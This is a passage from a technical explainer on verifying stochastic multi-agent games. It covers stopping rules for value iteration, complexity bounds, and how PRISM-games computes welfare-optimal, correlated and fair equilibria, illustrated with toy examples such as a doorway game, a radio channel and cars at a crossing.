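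With these numbers, one could merge the starting state with room A alone. In a larger game, though, the program is still computing the values of the exits and may not have determined which is lower. If they are equal, it might never do so. Kelmendi and colleagues leave the graph unchanged. As the bounds change, their algorithm searches for groups of states in which player 1 might wrongly expect to gain by staying, and lowers the upper bound there to that of player 1's best exit. Both bounds then converge to the true value, which gave turn-based games their first practical stopping rule with a guaranteed limit on the error.

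Previously, value iteration could guarantee its result only by running for a number of rounds exponential in the number of states and then rounding, which was impractical even for small games. In experiments by Kelmendi and colleagues, the extra work of computing an upper bound was either negligible or offset by a variant of the algorithm that uses simulation to skip parts of the model.

*Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2022) extended "optimistic" value iteration to turn-based games. This method guesses an upper bound slightly above the current lower bound and checks it with one update. For the hurrying robot, a guess of 0.89 becomes 0.8 + 0.089 = 0.889. The update did not raise the guess, so 0.89 is a valid upper bound. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023)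 gave the first stopping rules for total rewards, under three conventions, and for the long-run average reward.

### Concurrent games now have one too

The simple two-sided method works for the evader because every joint action gives the game at least an even chance of ending, so the players cannot stay in a cycle. The upper bound starts at 1 and falls to 0.75, 0.6875 and 0.672 over three rounds. Each round divides the gap between the upper and lower bounds by four, leaving a gap of 0.016 after the third.

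A correct stopping rule for value iteration on concurrent games with cycles took much longer to find. One proposed rule gave upper bounds below the true value in some games. Another could let the iteration run forever on games with end components. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) gave the first correct rule.

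They illustrate the difficulty with a snowball fight. One player hides and wants to get home dry, while the other has a single snowball. Running while the snowball is in the air means getting wet, and a throw at a hidden player misses, after which the way home is clear. If the first player runs and the second waits, the first gets home, slips and gets wet, or makes no progress, with probability 1/3 each. Solving the matrix game gives the update

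v = (1 + w)/(4 − 2w)

The estimates from below are 0, 0.25, 0.357 and so on, up to 0.5. The estimates from above stay at 1, because v = 1 also solves the equation. If the next round is estimated to be worth 1, staying hidden appears to guarantee 1, since a throw would miss and a wait would lead to that round.

The new algorithm finds end components where player 1's best choice in the current matrix games would let player 2 keep the play inside. It lowers the upper bounds there to what player 1 can get by strategies that leave. This is harder than in turn-based games because player 1 can choose to leave with some probability in each round. Even with a probability of 0.001, player 1 eventually leaves, and there may be no best strategy among those that leave.

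The algorithm covers the probability of reaching a goal and of staying safe, but not expected rewards. Grobelna and colleagues also left an implementation in PRISM-games to future work.

Value iteration can be slow even when its update rule is correct. In the doorway game, where robot 1 waits or dashes and robot 2 holds the door or slams it, each round replaces the estimate w with 1/(2 − w). Starting from 0, the estimate after k rounds is k/(k + 1), so it takes 99 rounds to reach 0.99. In the matrix game for that round, robot 1's optimal strategy is to dash with probability 0.01. By comparison, the evader's estimate comes within 0.01 of its limit in four rounds. A model checker can avoid this calculation by first searching the graph for states whose value is 0 or 1, but slow cycles also occur in states with values in between. In the worst games, the number of rounds needed without such a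 search is doubly exponential in the number of states n, growing like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

### How hard is the problem in theory?

For a Markov decision process, a computer can find the best probability of reaching a goal in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows whether this is possible for turn-based games. Deciding whether a game's value is at least q is in NP ∩ coNP, which means that both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The proof gives a fixed action for each state owned by one of the players, and checking it only requires solving the Markov decision process that remains for the opponent.

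Chen and colleagues showed that checking a whole rPATL formula on a turn-based game is also in NP ∩ coNP, provided that deadlines are not exponentially long and the formula does not use the convention that a run missing the goal is given zero reward. With that convention, their upper bound rises to the exponential-time counterpart, NEXP ∩ coNEXP.

Short proofs are harder to find for concurrent games. Good strategies sometimes need probabilities as small as 2^(−2ⁿ), and for n = 30, writing one down takes about a billion binary digits. Asadi and Chatterjee solved this problem in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (November 2026) by writing numbers as short sums of signed powers of two. For example, 2⁻¹ − 2^(−2ⁿ) has 2ⁿ − 1 significant binary digits but only two terms in this form.

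A proof that a value is nearly right can consist of a strategy for each player and lower and upper bounds for every state. To check the bounds, a computer applies one update and confirms that no lower bound falls and no upper bound rises. This works because the game is first replaced with one that discounts the future extremely slightly, which leaves the equations with only one solution. Approximating the value of a concurrent game is therefore in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Turn-based games are in this class too, and a polynomial-time method for concurrent games would also settle the open question of whether turn-based games can be solved in polynomial time.

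The value can be irrational, such as 2 − √2, which suggests that comparing it exactly with a bound is harder. Asadi and Chatterjee proved that this comparison is at least as hard as telling whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number, when that number may have exponentially many digits. This holds even if nothing in the model is random, each player has two actions and the bound is 1/2. They also reduced the problem to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. A computer can decide that with polynomial memory, but the known algorithms are impractical. If the members of a coalition must randomise separately, the comparison still reduces to polynomial equations, but Brice and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even with three players and three states.

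### When the value equals the bound

Even an exact value does not always determine whether an rPATL formula holds. In the doorway game, for example, the value is 1 but robot 1 cannot attain it. *Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) studies such games from the opponent's side. In the doorway game, robot 2 can secretly toss a coin at the start to choose between never slamming the door and slamming it with probability 1/2 at each step. If robot 1 never dashes, there is an even chance that the door never moves and robot 1 never gets through. If robot 1 ever dashes, it risks being crushed. Its probability of getting through can therefore be arbitrarily close to 1 but is always below 1.

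⟨⟨2⟩⟩ P<1 [F through] is therefore true under the definition. A model checker that compares the value with the bound would report it as false, because 1 is not less than 1.

Both sides can also fail to enforce their aims. Suppose a slam while robot 1 waits jams the door only halfway, so that robot 1 then gets through with probability 0.5. The value is now 0.5. Robot 1 cannot guarantee 0.5, because any dash carries a risk and waiting forever lets robot 2 hold the door. But robot 2 cannot keep the probability strictly below 0.5 either. If it is certain to slam sooner or later, robot 1 can just wait and get 0.5. Otherwise, at some step robot 2 slams with probability at most 0.5, and robot 1 can wait until then and dash. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [F through] and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ P<0.5 [F through] are both false. As in the matching game under ATL, neither agent can enforce its aim, which is possible here because the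 value equals the bound.

Asadi and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for whether a player can do strictly better than a bound in games with only one non-final state. They also give a slower test for games in which a player only has to keep the play safe. No one knows yet whether an algorithm can decide every PATL formula on concurrent games.

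## How are results computed when each agent has its own goal?

A guaranteed value is calculated by assuming that every agent outside the coalition works against it. *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* (Santos, 2020) calls this "an overly strong assumption" when those agents merely have different goals, because they may do better by collaborating.

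Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example with two users of one radio channel. Each user has one message and enough energy to transmit once. At every step, both users decide at the same time whether to transmit or wait. If only one user transmits, the message always gets through. If both transmit in the same step, their transmissions interfere, and each message gets through with probability q.

Suppose the messages have to arrive within two steps. If user 2 only wants to spoil user 1's transmission, user 1's best strategy is to toss a coin to decide when to transmit. User 2 then picks the same step with probability 1/2, so user 1's guaranteed value is (1 + q)/2, or 0.75 for q = 0.5. To hold user 1 to this value, user 2 has to use its only transmission to interfere. If user 2 instead wants to deliver its own message, the two can take turns, and both messages arrive with probability 1.

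### What makes a set of strategies stable?

Let σ contain one strategy for each agent, and let Eₛ(Xᵢ | σ) be the expected value of agent i's objective when play starts in state s. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium in s if, for every agent i and every other strategy σᵢ′ that i could use,

Eₛ(Xᵢ | σ) ≥ Eₛ(Xᵢ | σ with σᵢ′ in place of σᵢ)

A subgame-perfect equilibrium satisfies this condition in every state, including states the agents never reach if they all follow σ. This rules out empty threats. Suppose robot 1 decides whether to cross a narrow bridge before or after robot 2. The first to cross arrives on time with probability 1, and the other with probability 0.5. But if robot 1 goes first, robot 2 can ram it, and then neither arrives.

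If robot 2's strategy is to ram robot 1 on the bridge, robot 1 does best to wait, so robot 1 gets 0.5 and robot 2 gets 1. This is a Nash equilibrium from the start, since robot 2 never has to carry out its threat. It is not subgame-perfect, because once robot 1 is on the bridge, robot 2 would get 0.5 by letting it pass and 0 by ramming it. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, robot 1 goes first and robot 2 lets it pass.

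In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone. Some games without a deadline have no exact equilibrium. One example is the doorway game when robot 2's goal is to keep robot 1 out forever. Robot 1 can guarantee a chance of getting through as close to 1 as it likes, though not exactly 1, so one of the robots can always gain by changing its strategy. But if robot 1 dashes with probability 0.01 at each step, neither robot can gain more than 0.01.

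When each agent has its own goal to reach, nobody knows whether an exact equilibrium always exists. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026) report in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* that a 2004 paper claimed to give a two-agent game without one, but that a 2014 paper found a flaw in the claim. If the game has a deadline, an exact equilibrium always exists, because working backwards from the last step produces a subgame-perfect one. For every ε > 0, ε-equilibria exist for all the objectives that rPATL allows in its equilibrium formulas, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues define those formulas relative to an ε that the user fixes in advance.

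### All the equilibria of one state

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues introduced an algorithm for two coalitions in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018) and extended it to costs in a 2020 article. The algorithm merges the agents into two players, as in the calculation of guaranteed values. But each state now has two values, one for each player, so the one-shot game in a state needs two matrices and is called a bimatrix game.

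The example is a version of the stag hunt, in which players who hunt together get a high payoff but anyone who hunts alone gets nothing. Player 1 is a single agent and player 2 is a coalition of two. The actions b₀, b₁ and b₂ mean that none, one or both of the coalition's members join the hunt. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then the coalition's.

| | b₀: nobody joins | b₁: one joins | b₂: both join |
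|---|---|---|---|
| a₀: player 1 stays out | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| a₁: player 1 joins | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

Player 1 can guarantee 2 by staying out, and the coalition can guarantee 4 the same way. If all three join, the payoffs are 6 and 9.

The algorithm finds the equilibria using labelled polytopes. Each action of either player is a label. A player's mix of actions has the labels of the player's own actions that it never uses and of the opponent's actions that are best replies to it. A pair of mixes, one for each player, is an equilibrium exactly when the two together have every label, since each action is then either unused or a best reply.

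Suppose player 1 joins with probability x. The coalition's payoff is 4 for b₀, 2 + 4x for b₁ and 9x for b₂. b₀ is best up to x = 4/9, b₂ is best from x = 4/9 on, and b₁ is never best. A strategy pair can therefore have the label b₁ only if the coalition never plays b₁. If the coalition plays b₂ with probability y and b₀ otherwise, player 1 gets 2 by staying out and 6y by joining, so the two choices are equally good at y = 1/3. Three strategy pairs have all five labels.

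| Player 1's mix | Its labels | Coalition's mix | Its labels | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay out | a₁, b₀ | b₀ | a₀, b₁, b₂ | 2, 4 |
| join with probability 4/9 | b₀, b₂ | b₀ with probability 2/3, b₂ with 1/3 | a₀, a₁, b₁ | 2, 4 |
| join | a₀, b₂ | b₂ | a₁, b₀, b₁ | 6, 9 |

The algorithm keeps the equilibrium with the largest sum, which is full cooperation, with 6 + 9 = 15. If the numbers are costs, it negates them, solves the new game and changes the signs back. If the table above showed costs, the best equilibrium would be a₀ with b₂, at a cost of 2 for player 1 and 0 for the coalition.

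PRISM-games writes the label conditions as a problem for an SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints. Each time the solver finds an equilibrium, the tool adds a constraint that excludes it and runs the solver again, until no equilibria remain.

When several equilibria share the largest sum, PRISM-games picks the one that is best for player 1, so the order in which the user lists the coalitions can decide who benefits. For example, if two robots have to pass each other and only one can arrive by the deadline, the tool picks the equilibrium in which robot 1 arrives on time.

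### From one state to the whole game

In state s, if the players pick actions aᵢ and bⱼ, the entries of the two matrices are

- z¹ᵢⱼ = Σ δ(s, (aᵢ, bⱼ))(s′) · v¹(s′)
- z²ᵢⱼ = Σ δ(s, (aᵢ, bⱼ))(s′) · v²(s′)

Here v¹(s′) and v²(s′) are the players' values in the next state s′, with one fewer step remaining. For reward objectives, the algorithm adds the current reward to each entry. It then finds the welfare-optimal equilibrium of the two matrices and stores the two equilibrium payoffs as the values of s.

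The computation is simpler once one player's outcome can no longer change, because that player has reached its goal or can no longer do so. The rest of the game is then a Markov decision process in which both players act to benefit the player whose outcome is still open. The finished player helps in the equilibrium with the largest total, but its own outcome would be the same if it got in the way. The computed value therefore depends on the finished agent helping, which a designer has to build in.

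The radio game with a two-step deadline shows the whole procedure. With one step left and neither message sent, the payoffs are:

| One step left | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | q, q | 1, 0 |
| User 1 waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If q lies between 0 and 1, transmitting is better for each user whatever the other does. The only equilibrium gives both users q.

| Two steps left | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
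|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | q, q | 1, 1 |
| User 1 waits | 1, 1 | q, q |

If user 1 transmits alone, its outcome is settled, and user 2 can transmit alone at the next step in the remaining Markov decision process, so the values are (1, 1). If both wait, the values are (q, q), from the previous table. There are again three equilibria. In two of them the users take turns, for a total of 2. In the third, each transmits with probability 1/2 and gets (1 + q)/2, the same as against a hostile partner. The algorithm keeps an equilibrium with a total of 2.

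Kwiatkowska and colleagues report the same two ways of taking turns for the game without a deadline. But the users cannot tell from the equilibrium condition alone which of them goes first, and if each expects the other to wait, they collide. In a correlated equilibrium, a common random signal could decide the order.

The result depends on the goals as well as on the channel. The query for delivering both messages is ⟨⟨1:2⟩⟩ max=? (P[F sent₁] + P[F sent₂]). If each user instead wants to be among the first to get a message through, it becomes

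⟨⟨1:2⟩⟩ max=? (P[¬sent₂ U sent₁] + P[¬sent₁ U sent₂])

If one user transmits, the other now gets 0 by waiting and q by transmitting too. If one user waits, the other gets 1, the most possible, by transmitting at once. Both therefore transmit immediately, and each succeeds with probability q. For q = 0.25 the total is 0.5, although it would be 1 if one user waited. A welfare-optimal equilibrium has the largest total of any equilibrium, but plans that are not equilibria may have a larger total.

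### What the method needs in order to work

When both objectives have deadlines, working backwards gives exact values and needs no further conditions. If only one has a deadline, the algorithm adds a step counter to the states and then treats both objectives as having no deadline.

When the objectives have no deadlines, the algorithm uses value iteration. It requires that, from every state and whatever the agents do, play settles both objectives with probability 1. For a reward objective, this means reaching the goal. For the probability of φ₁ U φ₂, it means reaching a state where φ₂ holds or φ₁ fails. A model checker can test these conditions by searching the graph of states.

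A waiting game shows what can happen otherwise. Two agents take turns choosing to stop the game or pass. If agent 1 stops, it gets 1/3 and agent 2 gets 1. If agent 2 stops, agent 1 gets 2 and agent 2 gets 1/3. Each would rather the other stopped, and they can pass forever.

Value iteration from zero first computes the result with one turn left, when the deciding agent stops. With two turns left, the deciding agent passes, because the other will stop on the last turn. With three left, the result is the same as with one. So in the state where agent 1 decides, the values alternate forever between (1/3, 1) and (2, 1/3), and their total alternates between 4/3 and 7/3.

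The same happens with probabilities in a game where the agent who stops gets a 1/4 chance of reaching its goal and the other agent gets 3/4. The values alternate between (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4), while their total stays at 1. The algorithm uses the total to decide when to end the run, because equilibria with the same total can divide it differently. In this game, that test would end the run with an arbitrary division.

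The conditions exclude some natural models. The radio game without a deadline fails them because both users can wait forever, and the row of three cells fails them if the robots can wait indefinitely. Kwiatkowska and colleagues write that the conditions did not limit their case studies in practice, but they also changed some of the models to meet the conditions. Even when the conditions hold, the values can rise or fall from one round to the next, and the algorithm gives no bound on the error.

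The strategies that the algorithm returns need randomness and one bit of memory, which records whether one side's outcome is settled and the agents have switched to the cooperative plan. If there is a deadline, the strategies also need a count of the steps left.

### Three or more coalitions

The two-player method forces three independent agents into two camps. This can change their behaviour, as an investment game in Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, shows. Three investors have €10 each and can put none, half or all of it into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor f and shared equally. If they invest k₁, k₂ and k₃, investor i makes a profit of

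(f/3)(k₁ + k₂ + k₃) − kᵢ

For f = 2, each euro invested returns only 67 cents to its investor. The only equilibrium is for everyone to invest nothing and make €0, although each would make €10 if all three invested everything. If one investor then cut its contribution to €5, it would make €11.67.

For f = 3, an investor gets its own contribution back and profits only from what the others put in. Every combination of investments is then an equilibrium, although the paper lists only two. In the welfare-optimal equilibrium, all three investors invest everything and each makes a profit of €20. If investors 2 and 3 form a coalition, each euro that one of them invests returns 2f/3 euros to the pair, so the pair gains from investing when f exceeds 1.5. In a version with three monthly rounds, the coalition also began to invest at smaller values of f than three independent investors did.

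With three players, the payoff of an action depends on products of the other two players' probabilities, so the conditions for an equilibrium are no longer linear. The method therefore goes through every possible support, meaning a choice, for each player, of which actions to use with positive probability. For each support, it looks for probabilities such that

- all the actions a player uses give that player the same payoff,
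- no unused action would give the player more, and
- the players' total payoff is as large as possible.

An SMT solver first gets 20 milliseconds to show that a support contains no equilibrium. If it fails, the tool passes the support to a numerical optimiser.

The shortcut of reducing the game to a Markov decision process no longer works either. When one of three agents has reached its goal, its actions can still affect the other two, and merging it with one of them would put the other at a disadvantage. The algorithm instead records which coalitions have reached their goals and which no longer can, and computes separate values for each combination. With three coalitions, a state can need up to 27 combinations, because each coalition has reached its goal, can no longer reach it, or is still trying.

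### Why finding every equilibrium is expensive

A matrix game can be solved in polynomial time with one linear program. No polynomial-time method is known for finding even one equilibrium of a bimatrix game. That problem belongs to the class PPAD, in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Deciding whether some equilibrium gives each player at least a certain payoff is NP-complete. The welfare-optimal equilibrium is harder to find than an arbitrary one, because this method has to find all the equilibria, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

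If each player has n actions, there are (2ⁿ − 1)² pairs of supports. A coalition of two agents with four actions each has 16 joint actions, so a game between two such coalitions has more than 4.2 billion pairs. The next table gives some solving times that Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured on standard test games with the faster of their two solvers. In dispersion games the players gain by choosing different actions, and in covariant games the payoffs are random but related.

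| Bimatrix game | Actions per player | Equilibria found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 8 | 6,051 | 1.8 |
| Dispersion | 12 | 523,251 | 6,368 |
| Covariant | 12 | 15 | 8.3 |
| Covariant | 16 | 103 | 764.8 |

These times are for a single one-shot game, and value iteration has to solve one for each unsettled state in every round. The covariant games show that solving can also be slow for reasons other than a large number of equilibria.

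The search takes longer when players are indifferent between their actions. In one game from the same paper, each player's action decides only the other player's payoff. Neither player has a reason to prefer any action, so all nine pairs of supports contain equilibria, with total payoffs from 2 to 5. Ordinary equilibrium searches can save time by discarding actions that are never better than some other action. Here that could discard the equilibrium with the total of 5, so PRISM-games has to apply a stricter test before it removes an action.

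Computation gets harder with more players. With three players, increasing the number of actions each has from three to five raises the number of supports from 343 to 29,791. On a covariant game, the time spent in the numerical optimiser rose from 7.6 to 5,801 seconds. The number of actions affects running time more than the number of states does. The multi-coalition tool solved a network model with four users, two actions each and almost 1.5 million states in under 15 minutes, while an investment game with five players, three actions each and about 59,000 states took 38 minutes.

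### Checking strategies that already exist

A designer may already have a strategy for every agent, for example from a protocol standard, and want to know whether any agent would gain by departing from its own. Rajasekaran and Vardi study how hard this is to check when there is a deadline, each agent wants to reach some set of states, and each strategy is represented by a small program with finite memory.

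A computer can check for a subgame-perfect equilibrium using polynomial memory (the class PSPACE). Checking for a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. This is surprising because a subgame-perfect equilibrium must satisfy the Nash condition at every point in the game, not only at the start.

The stronger condition, subgame perfection, is easier to refute. If strategies are not subgame-perfect, then after some history an agent can immediately improve its chance of reaching its goal with a small change to its strategy. In the bridge example, the history is robot 1 going first, and the change is robot 2 letting it pass. The program can guess the history, then compute and compare the agent's chances with and without the change. It never has to write out the exponentially large set of combined states.

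A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain from the starting state by changing its own strategy. Robot 2's improvement does not violate this, because robot 1 never goes first if both follow their strategies. An agent may be able to gain only by making several changes together, so the program has to evaluate complete alternative plans. In the worst case, this takes about as long as computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium from scratch by working backwards.

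The strategies may use only probabilities with a fixed number of digits, which excludes games whose only equilibria need irrational probabilities. The check also shows only that no agent gains by deviating, so strategies can pass it even when another equilibrium has a larger total.

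## Which joint outcome should be chosen when goals conflict?

A game can have several equilibria that treat the agents very differently. PRISM-games at first always chose the one with the largest sum of the agents' payoffs. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) added fairness as an alternative criterion, as well as correlated equilibria, in which the agents follow a common random signal.

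### Two cars at a crossing

Two cars reach a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or yield. The payoffs are simplified from a three-car example in the same paper. Each cell gives car 1's payoff, then car 2's.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 goes | −1000, −1000 | 5, −5 |
| Car 1 yields | −5, 5 | −10, −10 |

Car 1 does best to go if car 2 is certain to yield, and to yield if car 2 is certain to go. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomness, and in each of them one car gets 5 and the other −5.

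In a third equilibrium, each car goes with probability p. Going is then worth −1000p + 5(1 − p) to the other car, and yielding is worth −5p − 10(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 15/1010, about 0.015, which gives each car an expected payoff of about −9.93. The cars crash in only about one in 4,500 meetings, but both yield in 97% of meetings.

The welfare criterion, which maximises the sum of the payoffs, selects the two unequal equilibria, whose sum is 0, but does not determine which car should go. A social fair equilibrium has the smallest difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. Of the three Nash equilibria, this is the mixed one, in which both cars do worse than the yielding car does in the other two. The fairness criterion depends only on the gap, so an outcome that is equally bad for everyone can satisfy it. Other researchers maximise the lowest payoff instead, which here again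 selects the unequal equilibria, where the lowest payoff is −5, compared with −9.93 in the mixed one.

Minimizing total cost, like maximizing welfare, ignores how the total is divided among the agents. It also doesn't always minimize the time until everyone has finished. Two robots that arrive after 1 and 5 steps have a smaller total than two that both arrive after 4, but the second pair finishes one step sooner.

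### Letting a signal decide

The cars could do much better with a traffic light that tosses a fair coin and tells one car to go and the other to yield. A car told to yield knows that the other is going, so it would get −1,000 instead of −5 by going too. A car told to go would get −10 instead of 5 by yielding. So neither gains by ignoring the light, and each gets 0 on average.

This is a correlated equilibrium. A random device draws a joint action and tells each agent its own part, and no agent can gain by departing from its instruction while the others follow theirs. To find one, Kwiatkowska and colleagues solve a linear program with one variable for the probability of each joint action. For car 1, the conditions are

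- when told to go: −995 · p(go, go) + 15 · p(go, yield) ≥ 0
- when told to yield: 995 · p(yield, go) − 15 · p(yield, yield) ≥ 0.

Car 2 has two matching conditions, and the four probabilities must add up to 1. The sum of the payoffs is −2000 · p(go, go) − 20 · p(yield, yield). This sum reaches its maximum of 0 when the light always sends exactly one car. Any split of turns between the cars gives the same sum, but an even split also makes the payoffs equal.

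Choosing a fair outcome can lower the total payoff. In the original example, car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3, which can pass together. The total is largest when car 2 yields, with payoffs of 5, −5 and 5. The fair correlated equilibrium lets cars 1 and 3 go half the time and car 2 the other half. Each car then averages 0, so the total drops from 5 to 0. The fair Nash equilibrium, without a signal, gives each car between −9.3 and −9.9.

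A signal can also raise the sum of the payoffs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues make car 2 reckless by setting its payoff to −4.5 if all three cars go. Its payoff for yielding is −5, so it goes if it is sure that the others will. In the best Nash equilibrium, car 2 now goes alone, for a total of −5. In the best correlated equilibrium, cars 1 and 3 still go almost every time, for a total of nearly 5. One way to achieve this is to tell car 1 to yield as well in about one meeting in 2,000. When car 2 is told to yield, it then cannot rule out that only car 3 is going, in which case its payoff for going would be −1,000 because they would crash. Very occasionally, the signal also sends car 2 alone, so that car 1 has a reason to obey.

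This works only if car 2 does not see the instructions to the others. The paper calls the signals public, but its definition gives each agent a separate signal, and the conditions in the linear program assume that each agent knows only its own.

### How much faster is it?

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so allowing signals cannot worsen the best value of a criterion in a one-shot game. Signals also make the calculation easier. With eight players and three actions each, a search for Nash equilibria has to go through 5,764,801 supports, while the linear program for correlated equilibria has 6,561 variables. In a test by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the search did not finish in 30 minutes and the linear program took 22.8 seconds.

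The gain in full concurrent games varies more. The table gives solving times in seconds from the same paper, with a two-hour limit. A dash means the paper's table has no time for that combination.

| Model | Agents | States | Nash, largest sum | Correlated, largest sum | Correlated, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio protocol (Aloha) | 2 | 2,778 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| Radio protocol (Aloha) | 4 | 68,689 | 1,042.9 | 58.8 | – |
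| Radio protocol (Aloha) | 5 | 1,797,742 | – | 4,936.8 | over limit |
| Phone power control | 2 | 32,812 | 564.5 | 177.9 | – |
| Public good | 3 | 16,202 | 27.5 | 1.9 | – |
| Public good | 4 | 391,961 | 71.9 | 35.3 | – |
| Investors | 2 | 71,731 | – | 47.5 | 2,401.9 |

Parker (2024) puts the speed-up at 4 to 20 times in the slides *PRISM-games*. In the table, it ranges from almost nothing to about 18 times.

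Fair equilibria take much longer to compute because the tool defines the highest and lowest payoffs with "if … then" conditions, which require a general SMT solver instead of a fast linear one. A linear program can avoid these conditions by minimising M − m, where M is at least every agent's payoff and m is at most every agent's payoff. At the minimum, M equals the highest payoff and m equals the lowest.

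### What the signal changes in practice

In the radio protocol, each user has one packet to send and wants to minimise its own expected sending time. If k users send at once, each succeeds with probability q/k, and a user who fails waits a random time before trying again. In the equilibrium with the smallest total expected time, the users take turns, so the first is served much sooner than the last. In the fair correlated equilibrium, a signal picks who sends next, starting with equal chances and later favouring users who have had fewer opportunities. All users then have the same expected time, and the total differs from the smallest by less than 2%. Without a signal, two users can be treated equally only if both randomise, so they sometimes collide.

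In the phone model, a phone gets a better signal by raising its power but interferes with the others. With two phones, the total reward is largest when one raises its power just before the batteries run out and the other does so a step later. Tossing a coin to decide who goes first makes their rewards equal. With three phones, a shared coin toss also increases the total reward, because it can prevent phones from raising their power at the same time. Without it, the phones decide independently and sometimes interfere with each other.

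### A sum of probabilities is not the chance that all succeed

When the payoffs are probabilities, the sum is easy to misread. Parker's slides describe a welfare query for two robots as maximising their "joint goal probability", but the query adds up two separate probabilities. Take three ways of delivering two users' messages:

| Method | User 1 | User 2 | Sum | Difference | Both arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
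| One packet with both messages, which arrives half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Room for one message, always user 1's | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Room for one message, chosen by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is the same in all three rows. The fairness criterion rejects the second method but cannot tell the first from the third.

If the success probabilities of n agents add up to S, the probability that all of them succeed is at least max(0, S − (n − 1)) and at most S/n. This probability is between 0.8 and 0.9 for two robots with a sum of 1.8, and between 0 and 0.9 for ten robots with a sum of 9. A designer who needs both agents to succeed can use the query ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F (sent₁ ∧ sent₂)]. That query treats the agents as a team, so the resulting plan may not be an equilibrium for agents that each care only about their own message.

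### The best equilibrium in each state may not be the best overall

PRISM-games applies its criterion separately in every state, so it can miss better equilibria in which the agents' later behaviour depends on what happened earlier.

Suppose the two cars each choose to cooperate or defect before they meet at the crossing. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Considered on its own, this game has one equilibrium, in which both defect for a total of 2. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses a game with the same totals to argue that a designer who asks only for an equilibrium has implicitly chosen a total of 2 over a total of 6.

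The crossing makes cooperation possible because the players can base their choice of equilibrium there on what happened earlier. If both cooperated, they use the coin toss and get 0 each. If anyone defected, they use the mixed equilibrium and get −9.93 each. A defector gains 1 now and loses 9.93 later, so both cooperate, for a total of 6. The threat is credible because the mixed strategies are also an equilibrium. The stepwise algorithm fixes the best equilibrium at the crossing regardless of earlier play, so it finds a total of 2. Recording the past in the state would not help, since the algorithm would still choose the best equilibrium in each state.

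The stepwise method can also miss a fair outcome with higher payoffs. If the cars meet at two crossings in a row and have no signal, they can take turns and get a total of 0 each. An algorithm that picks the fairest Nash equilibrium at each crossing has them randomise both times, for an expected total of −19.85 each.

*Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) stores a set of achievable payoff combinations for each state and uses it to compute nearly optimal correlated equilibria that depend on the past. The method discounts future rewards and allows equilibria in which each agent could gain slightly by disobeying. Without that allowance, even approximating the best value within a constant factor is NP-hard. The running time grows exponentially with the number of agents, but the paper also gives a faster method for games in which only a few agents act at a time. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking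 Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang and Cheng, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a nearly optimal correlated equilibrium when two players take turns.

Instead of using a single score, a designer could set lower and upper limits on each agent's payoff. No algorithm can decide in general whether a Nash equilibrium exists within such limits. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, point out that this holds even for ten-player games that are certain to end. They give an exponential-time algorithm for an approximate version of the problem, which may answer incorrectly in borderline cases.

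### Can one agent's payoff be compared with another's?

Adding or comparing different agents' payoffs assumes that they are measured on a common scale. A Nash equilibrium does not need this assumption, because it compares each agent's payoff only with that agent's other possible payoffs. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) examines what assumptions are added by choosing a single equilibrium, using the example of electric cars that share a limited supply of power.

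At the crossing, multiplying all of car 2's payoffs by 3 does not change the equilibria. But the sum is now 10 if car 2 goes and −10 if car 1 goes, so under the welfare criterion car 2 always goes. Adding 10 to car 2's payoffs instead does not change which equilibrium has the largest sum, but it does change which one is fairest. Both cars now get 5 when car 1 goes, so the fairest choice is for car 1 to go every time.

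Adding agents' payoffs requires a common unit, and subtracting one from another to compare them also requires a common zero. Hall and colleagues note that whether a factor of 3 in one agent's payoffs should count depends on whether it reflects a real need that someone has measured or reported accurately. Probabilities share a scale, but adding them still treats a gain of 0.1 as equally valuable whichever agent receives it.

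### One coalition with several goals

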